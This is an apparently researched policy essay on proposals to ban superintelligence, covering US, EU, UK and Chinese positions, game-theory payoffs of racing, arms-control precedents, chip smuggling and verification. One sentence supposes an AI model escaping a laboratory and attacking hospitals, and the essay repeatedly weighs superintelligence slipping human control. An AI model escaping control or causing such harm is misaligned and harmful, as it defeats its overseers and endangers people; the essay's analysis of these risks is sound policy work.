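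The Sanders–Casar bill uses the same threshold for its pause. If Larkspur trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, it would have extra duties in Paris but would have to stop in Texas.

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Companies may not, for instance, use it to score people's general social behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated settings. But the Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, and it is based on the assumption that developers can make a powerful model acceptable by managing its risks. Supporters of a ban don't believe developers can do this for superintelligence. The EU would need to amend the Act or pass a new law to ban it. A member state that banned it before the EU did might face a legal challenge for obstructing the common market.

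European leaders have shown more interest in international rules than Trump or Xi. Before the UN meetings in September, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. China and the United States did not join them (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Binding measures could mean a ban or something much weaker, and leaving this open made the call easier for so many governments to sign.

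### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Trump and Xi met in Washington in the last week of September. According to a White House fact sheet cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

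The talks set no limit on what either country may build, and therefore produced less than even the first step in MIRI's proposed sequence, a joint declaration against first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on vital services. An incident channel could still be useful. If a model escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese hospitals, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The two governments might later use the channel to warn each other of large training runs, the next step in the sequence.

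Trump's account of China's position changed during the week. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also". Afterwards he told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading", and that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). If the second account is right, China may be more open to mutual limits than its public statements suggest. It would also have a selfish reason to want them, since a rule that stops the leader helps a country that is behind.

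### Does restraint hand the lead to a rival?

Sacks stated the argument behind the American policy: "A pause would not make America safer. It would hand the frontier to China" (Financial Express' *From 'hoax' to 'AI Force'* (2026)). Whether this is right depends on what the winner of the race would get.

Suppose the United States and China each choose once between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. The table scores each result for each country from 0 (everyone dies) to 4 (the best outcome for that country), with the American score first. The scores are invented, but they make the argument easier to check.

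| United States | China | If the winner controls superintelligence | If superintelligence destroys everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Holds back | Races | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Races | Races | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both countries race, each has an even chance of scoring 4 or 1, for an average of 2.5, minus half a point for the cost and danger of racing.

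If the winner can control superintelligence, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. On these assumptions, Sacks is right that the United States should not pause alone. But both countries would gain from an agreement to hold back if each could check that the other was keeping it.

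If superintelligence destroys everyone, however, a lead is worth nothing and a country never gains by racing. Racing lowers its payoff from 3 to 0 if China holds back, and makes no difference if China races.

Nobody knows which column is the true one, so let *p* be the probability that superintelligence destroys everyone, whoever builds it. The average American scores are then:

- If China holds back: 4(1 − *p*) for racing, 3 for holding back.
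- If China races: 2(1 − *p*) for racing, 1 − *p* for holding back.

If China holds back, America does better to race only when *p*, the risk of disaster, is below 25 percent. If China races, America does better to race too, unless disaster is certain. So at any risk between 25 and 100 percent, each country should hold back if it trusts the other to do so, and race if it doesn't. A politician who thinks the danger is serious but not certain therefore has good reason to want a treaty and to avoid stopping first.

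This is a problem for Leahy and Alfour's argument that any country should ban superintelligence even if it acts alone. With these scores, their advice is safe only if nobody could control a superintelligence, though it could also be right if racing itself makes disaster more likely because rivals cut corners. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 percent when China races alone and 65 percent when both race. America then averages 0.7 by racing and 0.8 by holding back. But holding back scores higher only if a second racer cuts everyone's chance of survival by more than half.

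The 25 percent line depends on the scores. If a government valued winning at 10 instead of 4, the risk would have to exceed 70 percent to deter it from racing against a rival that held back. Two governments could therefore agree on the risk and still disagree about racing, because one cared more about winning.

A country that expects to win may not want a treaty either. In the column where the winner keeps control, a country with a 90 percent chance of winning would average 3.2 if both raced, more than the 3 it would get if both held back. Racing becomes the better choice when the chance of winning is above about 83 percent. Trump says that the United States leads by at least a year and calls the threat to human existence a hoax, so refusing a mutual limit is at least consistent with those views.

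Yet a long lead also weakens the warning about a pause. If America is a year ahead, it could stop for six months and still be in front. But it could not stop for the 20 years in ControlAI's plan and stay ahead unless China stopped too.

The table leaves out that governments choose again every month, so a country can pause, watch its rival and resume if the rival races. It also leaves out that each government would have to control its own companies. Britain is not close to winning the race, so the fear of handing over the lead gives it much less reason to refuse a ban. Its stronger worry is that laboratories such as Google DeepMind would move their work abroad.

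### Policies that an election can change

Much of the American conflict comes from President Trump's decisions. On the first day of his second term, he cancelled the executive order on AI safety that President Biden had signed in October 2023, and the next president could cancel Order 14409 just as quickly. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors of the House bill, wants her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1" (*Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, The Standard, 2026). Trump can still veto a ban until January 2029.

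Policy can also shift without an election. In less than three months, under the same prime minister, the British government went from saying it could not turn AI off to calling for a line in the sand. China has no national election, so a change there would have to come from Xi or his successor.

Some interests would outlast all of these leaders. Any American president would want to avoid a world in which China alone had a controllable superintelligence, and any Chinese leader would fear the reverse. A ban that bound only one country would always conflict with that country's interest, but a ban that both kept would avoid this conflict and serve their shared interest in survival. Growth is also a lasting interest, and a ban would have an economic cost. But the American preference for voluntary rules over binding ones and dislike of the UN are policies rather than lasting interests.

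Elections can also undo a ban. If a Democratic president signed one in 2029, a Republican could campaign to repeal it in 2032, and Chinese negotiators would know that. A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate would be harder to abandon than an ordinary law, but it would need votes from both parties.

### What do voters want?

Polls suggest that a restrictive policy would be popular, although the wording affects what they show. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64 percent of Americans chose the option that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Someone who wants a permanent ban could choose that option, as could someone who expects scientists to agree within five years. The result is evidence of support for a ban with conditions for ending it, but little evidence of support for a permanent ban.

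In Britain, a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned in January 2025 found 60 percent in favour of outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. That is closer to a direct question about a ban, but "smarter-than-human" could describe even a calculator, which is better than people at arithmetic, so respondents may have had very different machines in mind.

Support for licensing looks higher. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* cites 2025 YouGov figures in which 90 percent of Britons wanted developers to get approval before training frontier models, and 95 percent wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI. The article does not give the survey questions. Oddly, 96 percent wanted audits of powerful systems, but fewer than 80 percent wanted a regulator, which would presumably make sure the audits happened. Few people will tell a pollster that they oppose shutting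 down something "unsafe", so the highest figures probably overstate how many would accept the drawbacks.

All these polls came before the Hugging Face break-in and the other incidents of 2026, which may have raised support. None of the polls shows whether people would change their vote over the issue. In the American elections in November, voters passed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures restricting data centres, but Landes reports that they were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and the strain on local services.

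## Did earlier attempts to control dangerous technologies fail?

Governments have tried many times to control dangerous technologies, and most of the resulting agreements had members that cheated. Several critics of AI treaties expect countries to cheat on a ban on superintelligence too.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published an early version of this objection. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) called bans and pauses "futile" because countries will not give up AI while their rivals are improving theirs. More than 30 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines, which are much less valuable than AI. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) add that nations cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened.

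In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control because it plans to cheat, and because it is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed down. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's open violations of the Treaty of Versailles, for which it did not suffer, and to the Soviet Union's poor record on nuclear treaties.

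Put together, the objection runs roughly like this:

1. Countries refuse or break agreements when they think their security or prosperity depends on it.
2. AI matters more to both than most of the technologies that earlier agreements covered.
3. Law-abiding countries would keep a ban while others cheated.
4. Therefore a ban would weaken the countries that kept it without stopping the rest.

Premise 1 is true, but examples of cheating alone don't show that a control regime failed. People commit burglary in every country, but hardly anyone concludes that laws against burglary are useless. The critics also have to show that the regimes achieved little.

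Thierer, Dodge and Hochberg don't reject every kind of control. Thierer accepts that treaties and sanctions can help with some malicious uses of AI. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, software and talent, although they describe the current controls as leaky. If leaky export controls are still worth having, a leaky treaty could still be worth having too. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that export controls leave America free to keep developing AI, so a leak does it less harm than a leak in a treaty would.

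### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with the American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining onwards, and its inspectors could go anywhere. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

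The Baruch Plan never took effect, so no country violated it. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed before international controls began, and it refused to give up its veto. Its scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

The episode complicates Dodge and Hochberg's view that a country behind in a technology will welcome limits. The Soviet Union was behind and refused them, partly because the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb whatever happened to the weapons. A Chinese negotiator could object for the same reason to a treaty that froze AI development while American companies were ahead.

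The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. All other members promised not to acquire any, and in return could use nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts material from declared reactors and plants. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, was written to support a superintelligence ban and cites the NPT's 191 parties as a precedent.

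Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but secretly tried to enrich uranium in the 1980s, partly at a site that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited. The inspectors could check only what Iraq had declared, and they discovered the scale of the programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency later introduced a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to more places.

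The inspectors did better in North Korea, where their samples suggested in 1992 that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. But after a decade of threats and deals, North Korea left the treaty in 2003, and other countries did not prevent it from testing a bomb in 2006, despite 14 years' warning.

Despite these failures, nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s. Today nine do, and three of those (India, Israel and Pakistan) never joined the NPT. The treaty does not fully explain this slow spread. The United States protected many countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Kennedy's fear may also have been exaggerated.

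Dodge and Hochberg point to a drawback of the nuclear bargain. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of 1953 offered other countries nuclear technology for peaceful use, and some of it ended up in weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. A superintelligence treaty that rewarded members with advanced chips would run a similar risk.

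The nuclear powers have also found it hard to agree on inspections of one another. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might be spies. The two sides settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal, which avoided the need for inspectors.

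IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control") argues that political will matters more than technical obstacles. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, inspectors saw only an agreed part of each arsenal, which was enough for both governments until relations broke down. The treaty expired in February 2026, and the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

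Partial inspection suited New START because small violations hardly mattered. Each side could deploy 1,550 warheads, so a country that hid 50 more would have exceeded the limit by only about 3 percent. Hiding even one superintelligence, however, might give a country overwhelming power or cause a global catastrophe.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of three governments that formally look after the treaty, began a secret weapons programme almost immediately, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

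Western governments had suspicions but did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme's civilian arm, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Thierer notes that Iraq and South Africa also ignored the convention.

This is the critics' strongest example. The convention helped make biological weapons shameful, and no government now admits to having them. But President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, and many generals doubted that the weapons were much use, so the treaty may have changed little. If an AI project that large stayed hidden for that long, it would defeat a superintelligence ban.

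Part of the trouble is that a single fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley, drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contrasts this with missile silos, which are easy to see and have no civilian use. Large AI data centres fall between the two. Their size and power use make them harder to hide, but the same building may serve customers, military planners and a banned training run.

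The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent staff of inspectors who visit chemical plants and watch countries destroy their stockpiles. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and then used sarin again in 2017. Britain concluded that Russia was behind the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018.

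Any member of the convention may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed agreement cites this as the model for its own inspections. But in the convention's first 25 years no member demanded one, even when several suspected others of cheating. The threat of inspection may have deterred some members from cheating, but nobody has seen an inspection work against a powerful country that wanted to hide something.

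The convention still achieved a great deal, partly because modern armies had little use for chemical weapons, which are unreliable in the wind and do little harm to troops in protective suits.

### Encryption, cloning and gene editing

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Companies could easily get permission to export software with 40-bit keys, but longer keys usually needed a special licence. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1997 a graduate student using about 250 computers found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many possible values, far too many for anyone to try.

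The controls failed to contain the knowledge. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters printed the program as a book, exported it legally, and scanned it into computers overseas. The government gave up most of the restrictions in 2000.

The regime did keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products abroad for several years. But the weak keys remained in old software, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use them.

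The failure of encryption controls does not show that chip controls must fail, because encryption needed no special hardware. But the restrictions on AI research that MIRI also wants would face much the same problem as encryption controls, since, as MIRI's summary accepts, software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

Limits on human cloning have held much better. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and dozens of countries then banned cloning people. A 2005 UN declaration called for a ban but was not binding, the United States never passed a federal ban, and there are no international inspectors. Even so, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists, although scientists in China cloned monkeys in 2018.

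Many countries also forbid doctors to make genetic changes to embryos that the resulting children could pass on. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui made such changes anyway, and his work became public in November 2018 after a journalist found the trial in a registry. Twin girls had already been born. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made its criminal law stricter.

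Campaigners sometimes cite human cloning to show that humanity can decide not to build something. It does show this, but people had little reason to clone humans. Cloning is dangerous for the child and offers most parents nothing they want, so scientists gave up little money or prestige by not pursuing it, and armies had no interest in it. By contrast, AI companies expect to earn trillions of dollars, and governments see AI as a source of power.

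### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best record of all these regimes. It requires countries to phase out CFCs, the chemicals in old refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Rich countries went first and helped pay for poorer ones to follow, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined, production fell by about 99 percent, and most of the ozone layer should recover by around 2040.

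The Montreal Protocol was also seriously violated. After 2012, emissions of the ozone-depleting chemical CFC-11 rose when they should have been falling. Scientists reported the rise in 2018, and by 2019 they had traced much of it to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions dropped again. The violation probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

CFCs were unusually easy to control. Manufacturers had found substitutes, so consumers gave up little. Instruments on the other side of the world could also detect a secret factory, because its product escaped into the air. Training a model leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. Superintelligence also has no obvious substitute, although supporters of a ban would say that specialised AI can provide many of the same benefits.

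### AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules aim to slow China's progress and do not ban any kind of AI. But they are the closest existing test of whether governments can keep track of chips, and the results are poor.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a senior executive of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with smuggling. According to the Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers worth $2.5 billion and diverted at least $510 million worth to China. The FBI accuses them of setting out fake equipment to fool auditors. The same trick could fool a treaty inspector who only counted machines, so inspectors would have to switch some on and test them.

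EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five American prosecutions and reports that the Commerce Department will require licences for advanced chips going to five more countries. In another case, federal authorities arrested a Californian accused of helping to smuggle servers worth over $300 million (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

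Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, long denied that such smuggling was happening. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he now believes it is, as WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports. He also said that Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

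Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips got through by two methods:

- **Diversion.** Known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100s or equivalent. The researchers reduced this to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling. The result was about 530,000.
- **Resale.** They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle, and added an allowance for private deals. The result was about 700,000.

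Combining the two gave a median estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The true figure could easily be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

Trade records provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 (CNAS (2025)), which is close to Epoch AI's count for that year.

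The controls may still have served their purpose. Epoch AI puts the smuggled chips at about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. If they make up a third of China's total, China has only about 9 percent of the world total, which seems low for the second-largest economy. But nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

A ban on superintelligence needs much tighter control than this. Within a year, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could train a model with a hundred times the compute that MIRI's draft treaty allows. Such a cluster would need only 1.5 percent of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have already delivered. Chip controls that keep a rival behind can therefore still let through too many chips to enforce a ban.

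In some ways a treaty would be easier to enforce than the present rules. Reselling smuggled chips is legal in China, whereas under a treaty the Chinese police would be supposed to stop it. But if the Chinese government decided to cheat, its police would protect the smugglers. American policy has also been inconsistent. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports that on the same day in December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its advanced H200 chips to China and the Justice Department revealed a smuggling case.

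### How a superintelligence ban compares

The table sorts the technologies by how far each feature helps or hinders control. Some placements are debatable, especially in the third row.

| Question | Helps control | Mixed | Hinders control | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see violations? | CFCs | Nuclear and chemical weapons, gene editing and cloning, AI chips | Biological weapons, encryption | Mixed: large data centres are visible, small ones and better methods are not |
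| Does a cheat need a scarce input? | Nuclear weapons, AI chips | Chemical weapons, CFCs | Biological weapons, encryption, gene editing and cloning | Helps for now, but less as training gets cheaper |
| How much does a cheat gain? | Little: CFCs, gene editing and cloning | Chemical and biological weapons, encryption | A lot: nuclear weapons, AI chips | Hinders: perhaps more than from any other technology, if the cheat can control it |
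| How useful is the technology in peacetime? | Little, or easily replaced: CFCs, cloning | Nuclear technology, gene editing | Very: chemistry, biotechnology, encryption, AI chips | Hinders: the same chips and methods serve ordinary products |
| Is one violation enough for disaster? | No: CFCs, chemical weapons, encryption, gene editing and cloning, AI chips | Possibly: nuclear and biological weapons | None | Hinders: yes, if nobody can control the result |

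The ban's greatest advantage is that frontier AI depends on a scarce input. McBride and Thierer concede that governments could monitor nuclear weapons effectively because the components were rare, expensive or hard to move. They argue that this is quickly becoming less true of AI. They are right about the trend, which is why most supporters want a treaty soon.

The ban does worst on the last three rows. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) says a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, because AI has countless civilian uses. A superintelligence ban is narrower and would leave most of those uses legal. But a company with good chips and researchers could still switch from permitted to forbidden work without buying anything new.

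No regime in the table faced all these difficulties at once. The record therefore supports the critics' claim that a ban would be unusually hard to maintain, but does not show that it would be impossible. Scher and colleagues accept that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but defend this one because they think superintelligence is uniquely dangerous.

### Choosing cases to fit a conclusion

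Supporters of a ban can cite CFCs, cloning and the fact that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while opponents can cite Versailles, the Soviet germ programme and PGP. Both lists are accurate, but neither is a representative sample of past attempts to control dangerous technologies.

A list of treaties probably makes dangerous technologies look easier to control than they are, because governments mostly sign treaties where they expect agreement to be possible. The hardest attempts, like the Baruch Plan, tend to end without a treaty. News coverage makes control look harder than it is, because violations make news, while a country's quiet decision not to build a bomb usually doesn't.

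The answer also depends on the standard for success. The NPT looks impressive compared with Kennedy's forecast but disappointing compared with its own promise of eventual disarmament. A different choice of cases could change the answer too. The table omits, for example, the landmine treaty, which reduced the use of a weapon without the great powers, and the naval treaties of the 1920s, which held for a decade or so and then collapsed.

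*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes a dispute over whether nuclear comparisons help or distract from what is new about AI. Such comparisons can help if people compare particular features and do not treat the NPT as a model for the whole problem. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, the speaker takes this view. The speaker says that others have done similar things before "to some extent" but warns the audience not to conclude that such a treaty would be normal.

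### Is one violation enough?

Most people call the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention successes, although members broke both. Nine nuclear powers are much better than 25, and each violation adds to the danger without ending the world. The case for a superintelligence ban, however, is that the first superintelligence may kill everyone if nobody can control it. By that reasoning, a ban that stopped 24 of 25 projects would still have failed.

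Writing in the magazine Persuasion, Miotti notes that people also doubted nuclear non-proliferation, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary who also supports a prohibition, says that humanity has been "fortunate" with nuclear weapons and cannot expect the same luck with AI. If Browne is right, the absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that controls will work.

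Four countries have built their first nuclear weapons since the NPT took effect in 1970: India, South Africa (which later dismantled them), Pakistan and North Korea. That is about one every 14 years, or roughly 7 percent a year. Only North Korea did so after joining the treaty, so counting members alone gives about 2 percent a year. If secret superintelligence projects succeeded at a steady yearly rate *q*, the chance that none succeeded in *n* years would be (1 − *q*)^*n*:

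| Yearly chance that a project succeeds | None in 10 years | None in 20 years | None in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 2% (NPT members only) | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 7% (all countries) | 48% | 23% | 3% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | Almost 0% |

The comparison is crude. Physicists knew how to build a bomb by 1970, whereas nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence, so the true rate could start lower. It could also rise every year as training gets cheaper. Still, the table shows that a ban would have to keep the yearly risk to about 1 percent to have an 80 percent chance of lasting the 20 years in ControlAI's plan, which is better than the NPT's record even among its own members.

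Supporters have three replies. The first is that nobody who understands the danger would want to cheat. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* points out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. This example doesn't help much, because North Korea did build the weapons, and on the campaigners' own argument, merely building a superintelligence could be fatal. The Soviet case is also discouraging, because people who believe a rival is cheating may cheat as well.

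Another reply is that a violation would not immediately cause a disaster. A cheat would have to collect chips, recruit researchers, run experiments and train a series of models, of which only the last might be fatal. The other countries could catch the project at any earlier stage. MIRI's cap on training is less than a hundredth of the compute that companies have already used for a single model without a disaster, so someone who slightly exceeded it would probably do no great harm. This is a good argument for a low cap, although better training methods will gradually reduce the safety margin.

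It also depends on inspectors detecting cheating quickly. Iraq hid its nuclear programme for about a decade, the Soviet Union hid its germ programme for about 15 years, and scientists took around six years to report the rise in CFC-11. A cheat who already had the chips and the methods might need only a few months for the final training run. Daley says that a regime that discovers a run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors' best chance is therefore to notice missing chips, unexplained electricity use or researchers who have stopped publishing, long before the run begins.

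Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that the most durable verification regimes arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. Two governments that both feared superintelligence would be in that position, and might accept inspections that seem impossible today.

The supporters' third reply, that delay is valuable even if the ban eventually fails, is the most convincing. Suppose the yearly chance that someone builds an uncontrollable superintelligence is 20 percent if companies race and 7 percent under an imperfectly enforced ban. Nobody knows the real numbers, but with these the ban would raise the chance of getting through ten years without one from 11 percent to 48 percent. Scientists could use the time to learn how to control such systems.

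A partial ban would cause a much shorter delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching today's frontier, and superintelligence could take longer.

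Supporters who rely on delay are also promising less than prevention, and they should say who would do the safety research and which AI systems the researchers could study. If a secret project succeeded after 20 years and nobody had learned to control superintelligence by then, the ban would only have postponed the disaster, though billions of people would have had 20 more years of life.

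## Would a ban do more harm than narrower rules?

Critics of a ban object that 20 more years without superintelligence would also mean 20 years without whatever good it could have done. They also expect a ban to shift work to less careful developers, and progress to jump when the ban ends because chips and ideas will have accumulated. Many of them prefer narrower rules, several of which legislators have already drafted.

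### Lost benefits

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, says in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) makes a similar case and adds materials science and climate research. Neither statement quantifies the benefits.

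Castro contrasts benefits that are "already tangible" with dangers that mostly "remain speculative". But the tangible benefits come from existing AI, which most of the proposals would let people keep using. A ban would mainly remove the benefits of future systems, which are also speculative. The American bill is an exception, because its precursor rules appear to forbid some models that people use today.

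Supporters of a ban reply that specialised AI could supply most of the benefits. Leahy and Alfour mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes and has led to large breakthroughs in biology. An example from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes Sanders, also supports this reply. Sanders had warned about scientists using AI to create viruses. Cato points out that these viruses attack bacteria and quickly overcame bacteria resistant to a natural virus, so they might one day treat infections that drugs cannot. The scientists designed them with a model trained on genomes. A ban on superintelligence need not affect such a model, although rules on biological precursors might.

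But Leahy and Alfour also cite mathematics and programming, where much of AI's contribution comes from general-purpose models. A ban strict enough to stop those models from improving would slow progress in both fields. Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI's benefits could come from specialised systems, so the claim that most of them could is a guess. It is more plausible for drug design than for office work, which is too varied for anyone to build a separate system for each task.

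### Less careful developers

ITIF expects China to carry on if America stops, which would leave the danger in place and put a rival in the lead. AI work could also move abroad without any government's help. Leahy and Alfour point out that companies could respond to a ban on data centres by building abroad, and the same applies to any ban that one country adopts alone. They add that several researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have already returned to China to join or found AI companies.

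Suppose Larkspur would have a 5 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built, and a careless foreign rival would have a 15 percent chance. If a ban stops Larkspur but the rival builds one anyway, the danger triples. The ban reduces the danger only if it also has a better than two-in-three chance of stopping the rival. Nobody has good figures for how careful different developers are, and the American companies' own accidents in 2026 make it hard to assume that they are more careful than their rivals.

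Casar replies that an American pause would slow China too. "Chinese models currently get trained on American models", he said at a conference in September, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. His argument has some merit, because training a model on a better model's answers is a cheap way to catch up. But this works only while the American models are ahead. Once Chinese companies had matched them, they would have nothing better to copy, and an American pause would not stop them from making progress on their own. Casar's other proposal, an enforceable treaty with China, is the better answer.

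### A jump when the ban ends

A ban on training does not by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. Researchers use the term "overhang" for the resulting gap between what developers could build and what they have built.

If a three-year pause stopped only large training runs, chip production and work on training methods would continue. If the supply of AI chips doubled each year and training methods became three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, the effective compute available would grow by a factor of 2^3 × 3^3, or 216, during the pause. Developers could then jump to that level in one step, instead of reaching it through a series of models that people could test and learn from.

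Governments can reduce the jump by restricting chips and research as well as training, as the MIRI draft does. In the example, cutting the yearly gain from better methods to 1.5 would reduce the factor from 216 to 27, and freezing the supply of chips too would reduce it to about 3.4. Governments can also lift the ban gradually. If they doubled the compute limit each year, in line with the supply of chips, training runs would grow no faster than they would have without a pause. The first new models would still benefit from three years of better methods.

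Governments can end a ban gradually only if they choose when it ends. If a treaty collapsed, or a country left it suddenly, developers could immediately use everything they had accumulated. They would not need new data centres, because better methods let existing ones run more powerful models.

### How much safety would justify the delay?

One way to weigh the delay against the danger is to count deaths. About 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Suppose the forbidden AI would prevent a share *f* of those deaths, over and above what permitted AI would prevent. A ban that delays it by *t* years costs 0.75 × *f* × *t* percent of the population. Extinction would kill everyone, so the ban saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

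0.75 × *f* × *t* percentage points.

| Share of deaths the forbidden AI would prevent | 2-year delay | 5-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 points | 0.04 points | 0.15 points |
| 10% | 0.15 points | 0.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 0.75 points | 1.9 points | 7.5 points |
| 100% | 1.5 points | 3.8 points | 15 points |

If the banned AI would have prevented a tenth of all deaths, for example, a 20-year ban would have to cut the risk of extinction from 5 percent to below 3.5 percent to be worthwhile.

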